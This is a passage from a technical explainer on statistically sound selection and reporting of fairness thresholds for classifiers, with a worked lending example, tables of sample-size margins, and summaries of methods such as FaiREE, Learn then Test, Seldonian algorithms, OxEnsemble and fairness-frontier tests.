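| 50 | 125 | 0.045 | 38% |
| 100 | 250 | 0.032 | 21% |
| 250 | 625 | 0.020 | 5% |

Refitting the threshold on even 25 repayers would usually improve on the frozen one, because the shift is so large. If the shift had been small, refitting on so few would probably have made the gap worse. Meeting the limit reliably takes about 250 repayers. If group B makes up a third of applicants, 625 people from that group means about 1,900 applicants in total. The lender also needs separate local records to check the result.

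Refitting thresholds on local data can give unsteady results. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) applied three models with frozen thresholds to pathology slides from another hospital. The models still caught nearly all the abnormal slides, but the share of benign slides they correctly cleared fell from about 50% to between 0% and 7%. The researchers then set new thresholds on random samples of local slides, aiming to catch 90% of abnormal ones. Across the three models, the average share of benign slides cleared was 23% to 33% with 20 local slides, 17% to 28% with 50, and 23% to 45% with 100. These are overall rates, and setting a separate threshold for each patient group would leave even fewer slides per threshold.

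Some corrections need no local outcomes. *ARMD-Predict* adjusts each prediction for local prevalence:

logit(local prediction) = logit(original prediction) − logit(training prevalence) + logit(local prevalence),

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. If resistance is twice as common locally, at 40% instead of 20%, a prediction of 0.30 becomes 0.53. This assumes that resistant and susceptible cases each look the same at every site. It also applies one correction to everyone, so it can't fix a change that affects only one group.

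Asiaee and Aryan estimate a separate base rate for each group from unlabelled local data. In the recession example, the lender sees group B's approval rate fall to 0.409. With a TPR of 0.78 and an FPR of 0.25, the new base rate must be (0.409 − 0.25)/(0.78 − 0.25), or 30%. Their method then corrects the scores and chooses thresholds for demographic parity. The lender could reach parity using the local scores alone, but the base rates help it find the most accurate thresholds among those that give parity. If the link between features and repayment has also changed, the estimate will be wrong, and unlabelled data may not reveal the error.

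Where enough local data exist, refitting can work well. Ding and colleagues compared one national income model with separate models and thresholds for each state. Both approaches nearly eliminated the national gap between White and Black people, which was 0.3 points with national thresholds and −0.6 with state ones. Accuracy was 80.2% with the state approach and 79.2% with the national one, but state models were also about a point more accurate before any fairness adjustment, so the accuracy gain seems to come from the models and not the thresholds. A national gap near zero can also hide gaps in opposite directions in different states.

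Thresholds sometimes transfer without refitting. In *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025) learned thresholds for 60 groups of texts from one detector's scores and applied them to nine detectors. The average of five fairness gaps fell from 0.89 to 0.61, and only one detector, RADAR, got slightly worse. The remaining gaps are very large, though chance probably inflates them because each group has only about 80 test texts.

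## Can a point be chosen so that the fairness limit holds with a stated probability?

Yes, if the development split has enough people from each group and the model's future users resemble them. The lender states a fairness limit a and a failure probability d, then uses a method that puts the true gap above a in at most a share d of development samples. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, write this as

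P(true gap ≤ a) ≥ 1 − d,

where the probability covers the random draw of the data and any randomness in the method. They call such a guarantee "finite-sample" because it holds at the sample size the developer actually has. Several earlier methods keep the gap only within a plus an amount that vanishes as the data grow, which doesn't help a lender with 200 repayers in a group.

### A stricter limit on the development split

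The simplest remedy is to aim for a gap smaller than the limit. Suppose both groups have a TPR near 0.80 and the larger group has nine times as many positives. If the lender fits one pair of thresholds to reach a chosen development gap, the true gap varies around that value with the standard error given earlier. The table uses a normal approximation to show how strict the development limit must be for the true gap to stay within 0.05 in 95% of samples.

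| Positives in the smaller group | Standard error | Safety margin | Development limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | More than 0.05 | None is strict enough |
| 400 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 1,600 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 6,400 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.041 |

Requiring exact parity on the development split becomes strict enough at about 270 positives, and beyond that the margin roughly halves each time the groups quadruple in size. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) proves a bound of the same form for its own method. With high probability, the gap is at most the limit plus C/√N, where N is the smallest group's sample size and C is a constant. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so the lender can't use it to calculate the margin to subtract.

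These margins are meant to keep the true gap within the limit. If the lender also wants the measured gap to pass on a test split of the same size, the margin must cover that split's measurement error too, which makes it about 1.4 times as large. With 1,600 positives, it rises from 0.017 to 0.025.

### How FaiREE chooses a pair of thresholds

*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) replaces the normal approximation with a calculation that works for any distribution of scores. Its method takes a trained model and a development split that the model hasn't seen. For equal opportunity, it has four steps.

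1. Score the positives in each group and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Each score is a possible threshold for its group.
2. For each pair of thresholds, one per group, calculate the chance that the true TPR gap exceeds a.
3. Keep the pairs whose chance is at most d.
4. Estimate the error rate of each remaining pair and choose the lowest.

Step 2 uses the Beta distribution from the earlier discussion of fitting error, which describes the true share of a group's positives on either side of its threshold. The true gap is the difference between two such shares, one for each group, and the two are independent. The chance of failure is therefore

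P(|B₁ − B₂| > a),

where B₁ and B₂ are draws from the two groups' Beta distributions. It depends only on the ranks and the group sizes. If scores can tie, the calculation gives an upper bound on the chance. Li and colleagues estimate it by drawing 1,000 random values.

The lender's group thresholds give development TPRs of 0.80 among 600 repayers in group A and 0.78 among 200 in group B. A pair of thresholds at those ranks has about a 20% chance of a true gap above 0.05, so FaiREE would discard it at d = 0.05. A pair with a TPR of exactly 0.80 in both groups has about a 13% chance, and FaiREE would discard it too. TPRs vary less from sample to sample when they are close to 1, so pairs start to qualify when both TPRs are about 0.89. The lender would have to lower both thresholds to reach that level, and would then approve more defaulters.

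There are 120,000 possible pairs of thresholds here. Li and colleagues shorten the list by taking each threshold for one group and calculating which threshold the most accurate fair rule would use for the other group. This leaves at most one pair for each positive example in the first group. The shortcut can miss the most accurate pair if the model's scores are far from the true probabilities, but the fairness calculation for each pair is still valid.

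### How many positives each group needs

Li and colleagues prove that at least one pair qualifies if each group has

n ≥ log(d/2) / log(1 − a)

positives, rounded up. With d = 0.05, this is 72 for a limit of 0.05 and 368 for a limit of 0.01. In the lender's group B, where 40% of applicants repay, 72 repayers means about 180 applicants. Demographic parity needs the same numbers, but everyone in the group counts towards them. Equalized odds replaces d/2 with d/4 and needs that many records in each of the four combinations of group and outcome, which gives 86 and 437.

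Meeting the minimum ensures that a qualifying pair of thresholds exists, but that pair may be useless. The formula comes from the most extreme pair, in which each group's threshold is the highest score among its sampled positives. The chance that more than a share a of a group's positives score above the highest of n sampled positives is (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance that this happens in at least one of two groups is at most 2(1 − a)ⁿ, and setting this to d gives the formula. A lender using that pair would refuse nearly every repayer in both groups, so the TPRs would match only because both were near zero.

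A useful pair takes far more data. The last column below uses the normal approximation and assumes two groups with equal numbers of positives.

| Fairness limit | Positives per group for any pair to qualify | Positives per group for a pair with TPRs of 0.80 to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | about 125 |
| 0.05 | 72 | about 490 |
| 0.01 | 368 | about 12,300 |

The first number grows roughly in proportion to 1/a and the second in proportion to 1/a², so the gap between them widens as the limit tightens.

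### Choosing among the pairs that qualify

The calculation in step 2 applies to each pair separately, but step 4 picks one pair using the same data, which can introduce selection bias. Li and colleagues therefore use a stricter d in their theorem about the chosen pair. If M pairs qualify and the lender wants an overall failure probability of 0.05, each pair must have a failure probability of at most 0.05/M. With M = 100, that is 0.0005, and the minimum number of positives per group for a limit of 0.05 rises from 72 to 162. A thousand random draws are also too few to estimate a probability that small, so the lender would need many more or an exact calculation.

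Dividing by M is cautious, because neighbouring pairs make nearly the same decisions and tend to fail together. In the experiments, choosing a pair seems to have weakened the guarantee only a little. Li and colleagues tested FaiREE for equal opportunity on three simulated and three real datasets, with three limits for each, and the 95th percentile of the chosen pair's gap was within the limit in all 18 cases.

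Another option is a margin that covers every pair at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Li and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs, limits how far a group's measured rate can be from its true rate at any threshold. The lender could then compare as many pairs as it liked. But with 400 and 3,600 positives, the margin at d = 0.05 is 0.099, compared with 0.035 for a single pair. The smaller group would need about 1,560 positives before the margin fell below 0.05.

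### FaiREE and FairBayes

Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, which derives group thresholds from a formula for the most accurate classifier within the limit. The formula is correct for a whole population, but FairBayes applies it to sample estimates without a margin for error. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 records with heavy-tailed features. On average, the smaller group had 120 positives and the larger had 490.

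| Limit | FairBayes: average gap | FairBayes: 95th percentile | FairBayes: accuracy | FaiREE: average gap | FaiREE: 95th percentile | FaiREE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.117 | 0.265 | 0.663 | 0.028 | 0.073 | 0.621 |
| 0.12 | 0.149 | 0.297 | 0.656 | 0.046 | 0.115 | 0.657 |
| 0.16 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.646 | 0.063 | 0.157 | 0.669 |

On average, FairBayes exceeded the limit at all three settings. FaiREE lost about four points of accuracy at the strictest limit, 0.08, and none at the other two. The loss may have occurred because 0.08 is close to the tightest limit that a pair with TPRs of 0.80 could meet with so few positives.

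The comparison shows that a margin is necessary, but not that FaiREE's is the best one. A developer could also give FairBayes a stricter limit on the development split, which Li and colleagues didn't test. FaiREE's average gap was only about a third of the limit, so a method with a smaller margin might have met the same limit with higher accuracy.

### Methods that test candidates and may return none

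In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues turn the choice of a setting into a series of hypothesis tests. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the user starts with any trained model and chooses a risk to control, meaning the average of some loss over new cases. For each candidate setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit. It keeps the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests, and the user can choose any of them.

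A lender could use the fairness gap as the risk. With 20 candidates and d = 0.05, the simplest correction is to test each one at 0.0025, which makes the margin about 1.7 times as large as it would be for a single candidate. With 1,600 positives in the smaller group, the largest development gap that passes would fall from 0.033 to 0.020. With 400 positives, no candidate could pass.

If the lender can order the candidates sensibly beforehand, it can avoid this penalty by testing each in turn at the full 0.05 and stopping at the first failure. Repair levels have a natural order, from full repair down to none, so the last level to pass is the mildest repair that the data support. As before, the lender has to fit the quantile map on other people first.

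Thomas and colleagues took a different approach in 2019, which they call Seldonian algorithms. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes them, the user states a constraint, and the algorithm returns a solution only if there is enough evidence that it meets the constraint. A typical version chooses one candidate on the first part of the data, then runs a safety test on the second part by calculating an upper confidence bound on the constrained quantity. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

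Only one candidate reaches the safety test, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary, but the test uses fewer people. Suppose the lender reserves half its repayers for the safety test, 300 from group A and 100 from group B. If both groups' TPRs are near 0.80, the standard error of the gap is 0.046. Even if the measured gap were zero, its 95% upper bound would be 0.076, so no candidate with TPRs near 0.80 could pass a limit of 0.05.

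*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier preprint by Thomas and colleagues, suggests falling back on the existing system when the algorithm finds no solution. This is sensible if the existing system is acceptable, but if that system is the lender's single threshold, with its gap of 0.20, the fallback keeps the unfairness the lender set out to remove.

In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), Weber, Metevier and colleagues define "No Solution Found" as fair, and they acknowledge that an algorithm could satisfy their fairness guarantee by never returning anything else. They therefore add a requirement that if a fair solution exists, the probability of returning such a solution must approach 1 as the data grow. FaiREE's minimum sample size leaves a similar loophole, but FaiREE returns a useless pair instead of no pair.

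### A floor for each group's true positive rate

A limit on the gap allows a model to be equally bad for everyone. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026), in *OxEnsemble*, argue that this is dangerous in medicine, where a model that never diagnoses a disease satisfies equal opportunity perfectly. They prefer a minimum recall, which is a floor on the TPR of every group. To reach a floor k on the test split, the smallest group's TPR on the validation split should be at least

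k + z √[k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n)],

where m and n are the group's positives in the validation and test splits, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a floor of 0.70, the validation TPR must be 0.85 with 50 positives in each split and 0.78 with 200. The formula assumes that both splits come from the same population and that each has at least about 20 positives from the group. It includes the measurement error of the test split, so a larger test split lowers the TPR that the developer has to reach.

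OxEnsemble also reduces the training data lost to validation. It trains 21 classifiers on top of one shared image network. Each classifier trains on a different part of the data and uses the part left out to enforce its fairness constraint. The final prediction is a majority vote.

Rystrøm and colleagues prove that the vote preserves the floor if, among each group's positives, the classifiers are more likely to be right by a large majority than wrong by a large majority. If their errors are independent, a TPR above 0.50 for every classifier is enough. Classifiers that share a network and much of their training data won't make independent errors, but the condition mostly held in the experiments once the TPR was above 0.50.

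The vote protects equal opportunity less. Suppose 21 independent classifiers each have a TPR of 0.70 for one group and 0.60 for another. The vote raises these rates to about 0.97 and 0.83, which widens the gap from 0.10 to about 0.15.

The experiments covered three medical imaging datasets, with three train–test splits each. The table compares OxEnsemble with OxonFair, the toolkit OxEnsemble uses to enforce each classifier's constraint.

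| Dataset | OxEnsemble: accuracy | OxonFair: accuracy | OxEnsemble: fairness violation | OxonFair: fairness violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairVLMed (glaucoma) | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.057 | 0.048 |
| HAM10000 (skin cancer) | 0.707 | 0.679 | 0.067 | 0.082 |

OxEnsemble was more accurate on all three datasets and had the smaller violation on two. Rystrøm and colleagues also average the best accuracy available at each floor between 0.50 and 1. On this measure, OxEnsemble scored 67.7% on Fitzpatrick17k, compared with 57.0% for an ensemble without constraints and 51.3% for a single ordinary model. On HAM10000, it scored 71.1%, compared with 69.8% for the next-best ensemble.

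These results support ensembles as a way to use scarce data, but three splits are too few to show whether a floor holds 95% of the time. The margin may also have been too small on Fitzpatrick17k, where the smallest group has 60 positives. Rystrøm and colleagues chose the split sizes so that a validation TPR of 0.70 would secure 0.50 on the test data. The smallest group would have about 20 positives in the validation split (33% of the records) and 15 in the test split (25%). By their formula, 95% confidence would then require a validation TPR of 0.78, and a TPR of 0.70 gives about 88% confidence.

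### Accuracy, small groups and changed populations

The accuracy lost to a guarantee depends mainly on how tight the limit is for the available data. With an equal opportunity limit of 0.07, FaiREE's accuracy was 0.845 on Adult and 0.654 on COMPAS, compared with 0.847 and 0.658 for FairBayes. FairBayes's average gap exceeded the limit on both datasets, so part of its small advantage came from violating the limit.

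Tightening the fairness limit slightly can greatly reduce accuracy. For equalized odds on Adult, FaiREE's accuracy was 0.845 at a limit of 0.10 but only 0.512 at 0.07. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. The TPR gap at the stricter limit averaged 0.002, which suggests the thresholds were so low that FaiREE predicted a high income for nearly all high earners and about two thirds of everyone else. FaiREE uses one fixed threshold per group, and without randomization there may have been no better pair of thresholds that kept both the TPR and FPR gaps within the limit.

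A less obvious example is German Credit, where FaiREE's accuracy for equalized odds at a limit of 0.07 was 0.702, close to FairBayes's 0.722 for equal opportunity. But 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good credit risks, and the TPR gap averaged 0.001, so the chosen rule was probably approving almost everyone. A developer should therefore compare any guaranteed point with a rule that gives everyone the same answer, because such a rule meets every limit. Xian and Zhao also show that errors in the model's scores can reduce accuracy more when the limit is very small.

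Error can increase further if the law or a contract forbids using a person's group when making a decision. Hou and Zhang's method allows for this by using group labels only to fit the rule. The rule then has to rely on features that partly predict the group, and mistakes in that prediction add to the error. Hou and Zhang find that useful predictions may be impossible if the limit is too strict.

For small groups, FaiREE's formula also gives the tightest limit that the data could support. With d = 0.05, the formula can't guarantee a limit below about 0.12 with 30 positives in each group, or below about 0.17 with 20, even for a useless pair. It slightly overstates both figures. A lender in this position can collect more records, accept a looser limit or a higher failure probability, or conclude that it can't yet give a guarantee. Merging several small groups into one would allow a tighter limit,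 but the guarantee wouldn't cover each group separately.

All these guarantees depend on new people coming from the same population as the development split, so they wouldn't protect the lender in its second town. A larger margin helps only if the lender has some idea of how large the change could be.

### What the probability means for one model

The failure probability d describes the method over many possible development samples. If 200 lenders each drew their own sample and used a method with d = 0.05, up to about ten of them would have a true gap above the limit. Each lender's frozen thresholds have one true gap, and the lender can't tell from the guarantee whether it is within the limit. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the model is fair to 95% of applicants or on 95% of days.

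A guarantee about the average gap is weaker than one about the probability of a violation. A method could leave a gap of 0.01 in nine samples out of ten and 0.11 in the tenth. The average would be 0.02, but one lender in ten would be far over a limit of 0.05. Hou and Zhang, like Li and colleagues, therefore limit the probability of a violation. The bound from Cotter and colleagues also holds with a stated probability, but the developer still has to subtract the bound from the limit.

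When a method can return no solution, the share of deployed models that break the limit can exceed d. Suppose 100 lenders each run a safety test with d = 0.05. Twenty have a candidate that is truly within the limit, and 80% of those pass. The other 80 have a candidate over the limit, and 5% of those pass. The lenders therefore deploy 16 fair models and 4 unfair ones. The guarantee holds because 4 of the 100 lenders deployed a model that breaks the limit, but those 4 make up 20% of the models in use.

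## How should a chosen operating point be reported?

Anyone judging an operating point needs to know how the developer chose it as well as how it performed. A test gap of 0.04 is good evidence if it comes from a single setting fixed before testing and thousands of people in each group. It is much weaker evidence if it is the lowest of 50 test results, or if the smaller group has 30 people.

### What to include

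| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The source of the data, and how the developer split it, including any stratification and the random seed | A random split can't test a new place or period, and another seed would give different gaps |
| Counts by group and outcome in each split | The smallest count largely determines how precise the gap is |
| The formula for the gap, how people were assigned to groups, and anyone left out | The same decisions can produce very different gaps |
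| Every candidate tried, including abandoned ones | The best of many development results overstates the gain |
| The selection rule and the fairness limit, both fixed before the test | A rule chosen afterwards can make almost any method look best |
| The frozen settings: thresholds, transformation parameter, fitted map, mixing probabilities and seeds | Somebody else has to be able to apply exactly the same rule |
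| Each group's rates, the gap and the accuracy, before and after, on both splits | The baselines can differ between splits, and a gap can close because one group does worse |
| Intervals for the test gap and for the change from the baseline | A single number hides how much chance could have contributed |

How people are assigned to groups can change a group's size considerably. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, keyword matching put 136 documents in the protected ethnicity group, while software that recognises names put in 59.

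It also helps to report how many decisions the adjustment changed, as *Fairness Theatre* does for each method and attribute. One method changed 706 decisions when it adjusted for residency but none when it adjusted for gender, so it left any gender gap unchanged.

When thresholds are randomized, the developer can average people's approval probabilities instead of drawing a decision for each person, which removes the noise of the random draws from the measured gap. If 100 repayers each have a one-in-three chance of approval, their probabilities add up to 33.3 approvals, whereas one set of drawn decisions would typically differ from that by about five.

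### A worked report

The lender has 5,000 past applicants with known outcomes. It sets aside 30% as the development split, then 30% of the rest as the test split.

| Split | Group A repayers | Group A defaulters | Group B repayers | Group B defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (2,450) | 980 | 653 | 327 | 490 |
| Development (1,500) | 600 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Test (1,050) | 420 | 280 | 140 | 210 |

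Its record of the choice could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Last year's applicants in one town |
| Split | Random within each combination of group and outcome, seed 17 |
| Fairness gap | Group A's TPR minus group B's |
| Fairness limit | 0.05 in either direction |
| Candidates | 11: group A's threshold stays at 0.50, and group B's runs from 0.40 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01 |
| Selection rule | The most accurate candidate with a development gap of at most 0.03 in either direction |
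| Frozen setting | 0.50 for group A and 0.42 for group B, with no randomization |
| Test rule | Pass if the measured test gap is within the limit |

The results follow.

| | Development, before | Development, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's TPR | 480/600 = 0.80 | 480/600 = 0.80 | 336/420 = 0.80 | 336/420 = 0.80 |
| Group B's TPR | 120/200 = 0.60 | 156/200 = 0.78 | 85/140 = 0.61 | 102/140 = 0.73 |
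| Equal opportunity gap | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Group A's FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Group B's FPR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.794 | 0.781 |

The setting fails its test because the test gap of 0.07 is above the limit of 0.05. The standard error of the test gap, from the formula given earlier, is 0.042, so the 95% interval is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or about −0.01 to 0.15. This interval includes gaps well within the limit and gaps up to three times the limit, so the data can't settle whether the true gap is within it. The lender should report both the failure and the uncertainty.

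If the whole interval had been between −0.05 and 0.05, the lender could have said that the test supported the limit. If the whole interval had been above 0.05, the test would have been good evidence of a violation. An interval that merely includes zero doesn't show that the limit holds.

### Which interval to use for the gap

The interval above assumes that the measured gap is roughly normally distributed. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) uses the same large-sample approach for TPR gaps. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), bootstrapping takes more computation but gives practically the same limits when groups are moderate or large.

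Very small groups need a Bayesian interval instead. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* switches to one when any count is in single digits, while Ferrara and colleagues switch below 30. The lender's smallest count is 38, the number of repayers in group B it refused, so it can use the ordinary interval under either rule.

A more elaborate bootstrap can be less reliable than the ordinary one. In simulations with logistic regression, *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the target value 94% to 96% of the time. Intervals from a double bootstrap, which resamples the resamples, contained it only 90% to 93% of the time, although the double bootstrap did better than the ordinary one with linear regression.

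### A paired bootstrap for the change

The lender also wants to know whether the new thresholds reduced the gap. It can find out with a paired bootstrap, which takes four steps.

1. Draw a new sample from the test split with replacement, keeping the number of people in each group and outcome the same.
2. Apply the old and new thresholds to everyone in that sample.
3. Subtract the new gap from the old one, keeping the signs.
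4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

Here the new threshold changes decisions only in group B, where it approves 17 more of the 140 repayers. The gap therefore falls by 17/140, or 0.12, and the paired interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.18. If the lender treated the two gaps as coming from different people, the interval would run from just below zero to 0.24, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the thresholds might have had no effect.

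So the lender has good evidence that the thresholds helped, but not that they helped enough. Dividing the paired interval by the development gain of 0.18 gives a retained share of about 37% to 98%, even if we treat that gain as exact. The same comparison for accuracy gives a fall of 0.013, with an interval from about zero to 0.026.

The resampling scheme should match the fairness measure. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) resamples within each combination of group and outcome, as in step 1, for both equalized odds and the ratio of selection rates. This works well for equalized odds, but a selection rate also depends on how many people in the group have a positive outcome, and the scheme holds that number fixed. It would make the lender's interval for group B's selection rate under the new thresholds about 12% too narrow. For demographic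 parity, the lender should resample within each group, without also splitting by outcome.

### Why a trade-off curve from test data can't choose the point

Many papers plot accuracy against the fairness gap for a range of settings on the test split. Suppose the lender draws this curve and sees that a threshold of 0.40 for group B would have given a test gap of 0.04. If it switches to 0.40, the 0.04 no longer comes from an independent check.

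The lender should choose a setting from a curve drawn with development results and mark it on that curve. It can then add the test result for that setting alone, with intervals for both accuracy and the gap. A full test curve can show how steep the trade-off is near the chosen point, provided the caption states that nobody used the curve to choose the setting. The mark must stay on the chosen setting even if another point looks better on the test curve, as one usually will, if only by chance.

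There is good reason to report each group's results separately, because a small overall loss can hide a large shift in error between groups. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single linear model that serves two groups, and measure fairness as the difference between the groups' prediction errors. The developer chooses how much weight to give each group's error. Estimating the model from a sample always raises the weighted total above its minimum, but it can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. Even a carefully chosen point can therefore miss the trade-off the developer intended.

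Intervals drawn separately at each point also don't cover the whole curve, because with many points some of them will probably miss the true value. Fallah and colleagues derive a bound that holds along the entire curve at once and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group sizes.

### Inference for the fairness-accuracy frontier

A curve of the lender's 11 candidates shows only the best of those 11. Economists have studied a broader frontier of every algorithm that could be built from the available inputs. *Algorithm Design* (2026) defines it as the set of outcomes that nobody can improve in both accuracy and fairness. In this literature, accuracy means each group's average error, and an algorithm is off the frontier if another could reduce one group's error or the gap without worsening anything else.

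The true frontier depends on the whole population, so a developer can only estimate it. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, use the fact that the achievable pairs of group errors form a convex shape. Such a shape is fully described by how far it extends in each direction. They estimate these distances from data and work out their joint sampling error, which lets them test:

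- whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier, or a less discriminatory alternative exists
- whether leaving out an input, such as group membership, is optimal
- how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier

A lender could use these tests to learn whether its approach as a whole could be improved. They don't check whether one frozen pair of thresholds meets a limit of 0.05, and the lender still shouldn't pick a point from an estimated frontier and certify it on the same data.

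The lender may also know outcomes only for people it approved. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) address this problem for classification error and demographic parity. They check whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would put the existing algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct one alternative that improves accuracy for both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. With less extreme data, the developer has to assume that people with the same features would have had similar outcomes whether or not the lender approved them. The software and applications are still in development.

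### One fixed split or many

A single fixed split lets the lender test the model it will deploy. The test gap of 0.07 was measured on one trained model with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.42.

Repeated splits check the procedure that produced the model. Each repetition trains a new model, chooses new thresholds and tests them on different people. If the test gap exceeded 0.05 in 9 of 20 repetitions, the lender would learn that its procedure often fails with this much data, but not whether the frozen pair is one of the failures.

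Repetitions also reuse the same applicants, so their results are not independent. The spread across 20 splits is informative, but dividing it by √20 would make the average look much more certain than it is. More repetitions average out the random variation from the splitting, but they add no new applicants.

The lender can use both designs if it sets aside the final test split first. It can then repeat the whole procedure on the remaining 3,950 applicants, choose a procedure, freeze one model and test it once on the final split.

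### Testing whether an algorithm can be improved

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated splits to test whether an existing algorithm could be fairer without being less accurate for either group.

1. Split the data at random into training and test parts.
2. Use a fixed selection rule to find a candidate on the training part.
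3. On the test part, use a bootstrap to test three claims: that the candidate is more accurate for one group, more accurate for the other, and fairer. Keep the largest of the three p-values, so that all three claims need support.
4. Repeat the process and take the median p-value. Conclude that an improvement exists if the median is below half the usual significance level, such as 0.025 instead of 0.05.

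Without the halving, the median could be a false positive up to 10% of the time. If no improvement exists, each split tested at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, so on average at most 5% of the splits give one. The median is a false positive only if at least half of them do, and a share that averages at most 5% can reach 50% at most a tenth of the time. Testing each split at the 2.5% level lowers that limit to 5%.

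Using the median also makes the test harder to manipulate. An analyst who needs only one favourable split can keep trying new splits until one turns up. If the attempts were independent, 14 tries at the 5% level would give a better than even chance of at least one false positive. Attempts on the same data are correlated, so getting a false positive takes more tries but is still possible.

Auerbach and colleagues used data on 48,784 patients to apply the test to a hospital algorithm, which enrols the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a care programme. They measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year. Under the existing algorithm, enrolled Black patients had on average about 1.4 more illnesses than enrolled White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled.

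In each of seven half-and-half splits, the researchers trained a random forest to predict illnesses and set its cut-off on the training half. The enrolled patients in both groups were sicker than before, and the gap between the groups averaged 0.25. The median p-value was 0.0001. The average gap fell by 82%, but the test supports only the smaller claim that the gap can be cut by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy.

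The conclusion depended on the definition of accuracy. When they measured it by the enrolled patients' expected healthcare costs instead, they couldn't show that an improvement was possible. Such a result could mean either that no better algorithm exists or that the selection rule failed to find one.

A positive result shows that the selection rule can find an improvement, but it doesn't identify which algorithm to deploy. Auerbach and colleagues recommend choosing that algorithm by applying the rule to the entire dataset. This makes good use of the data but leaves no data for testing the final algorithm, so a developer with a fixed fairness limit would still need new data to check that the algorithm meets it.

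### How much evaluation choices can change the gap

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) adapts multiverse analysis from psychology. The researcher lists the plausible options for each choice and runs every combination instead of just one.

One study predicted public health insurance coverage from US census data and measured the equalized odds gap by race. Nine design choices, including model type, how to treat age and income, and where to set the cut-off, gave 61,440 combinations. Across these, the gap ranged from 0 to 1 and correlated only weakly with performance.

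The choice of how to stratify the train–test split accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the gap, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3%. Tiny groups may explain much of this. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and the gap was defined as the largest difference between any two groups, so moving a few people into or out of the test split could change it greatly. Five different seeds gave similar results, but with each seed the stratification options still produced different test splits, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of stratification from the effect of testing on different people.

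Simson and colleagues then kept each model's predictions fixed and varied the evaluation. They either compared all racial groups or compared the majority with everyone else, kept or excluded small groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets. These choices gave 28 gaps per model. For 94.51% of models, the largest and smallest gaps differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model had a gap of 0.64 under the standard evaluation, but 0.02 when they compared the majority with everyone else.

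Some of that range is noise from tiny groups, and the researchers included some poor options as a warning. But anyone free to choose the evaluation afterwards could make an unfair model look fair. Simson and colleagues advise against simply picking the combination with the best score and recommend publishing the complete results. Reevaluating a fixed model takes little compute. Even for the full design analysis, a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices almost perfectly.

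The lender could name one evaluation in advance for the pass-or-fail decision and publish its result alongside the gaps under the other reasonable options. Readers should know if the result changes when the lender defines group B slightly differently.

### What to do when the frozen point fails

The lender should publish the failed result with its interval and keep it in the record when a later version passes. The paired interval shows a real improvement over the old single threshold, which had a test gap of 0.19, so the lender could reasonably prefer the new thresholds while saying that they haven't met the limit.

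If the lender wants to choose new thresholds, it can add the old test split to its development data, which would raise the number of group B repayers from 200 to 340. It then needs fresh data before it can claim that the new thresholds pass. Reshuffling the same applicants into new splits isn't enough, because the failed test has already influenced the new choice.

Reaching a firm conclusion may require far more data than the original test. To narrow the interval from ±0.083 to ±0.02, the lender would need about 17 times as many test applicants, including around 2,400 repayers from group B. Sampling the groups more evenly would reduce the number needed. With 280 repayers from each group instead of 420 and 140, the standard error would fall from 0.042 to 0.036 for the same total number of repayers.

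Sampling groups more evenly can also help when the lender retrains the model. Fallah and colleagues find that if the groups differ greatly and the lender can't learn their features from other sources, it should collect repayment data on similar numbers of borrowers from each group.

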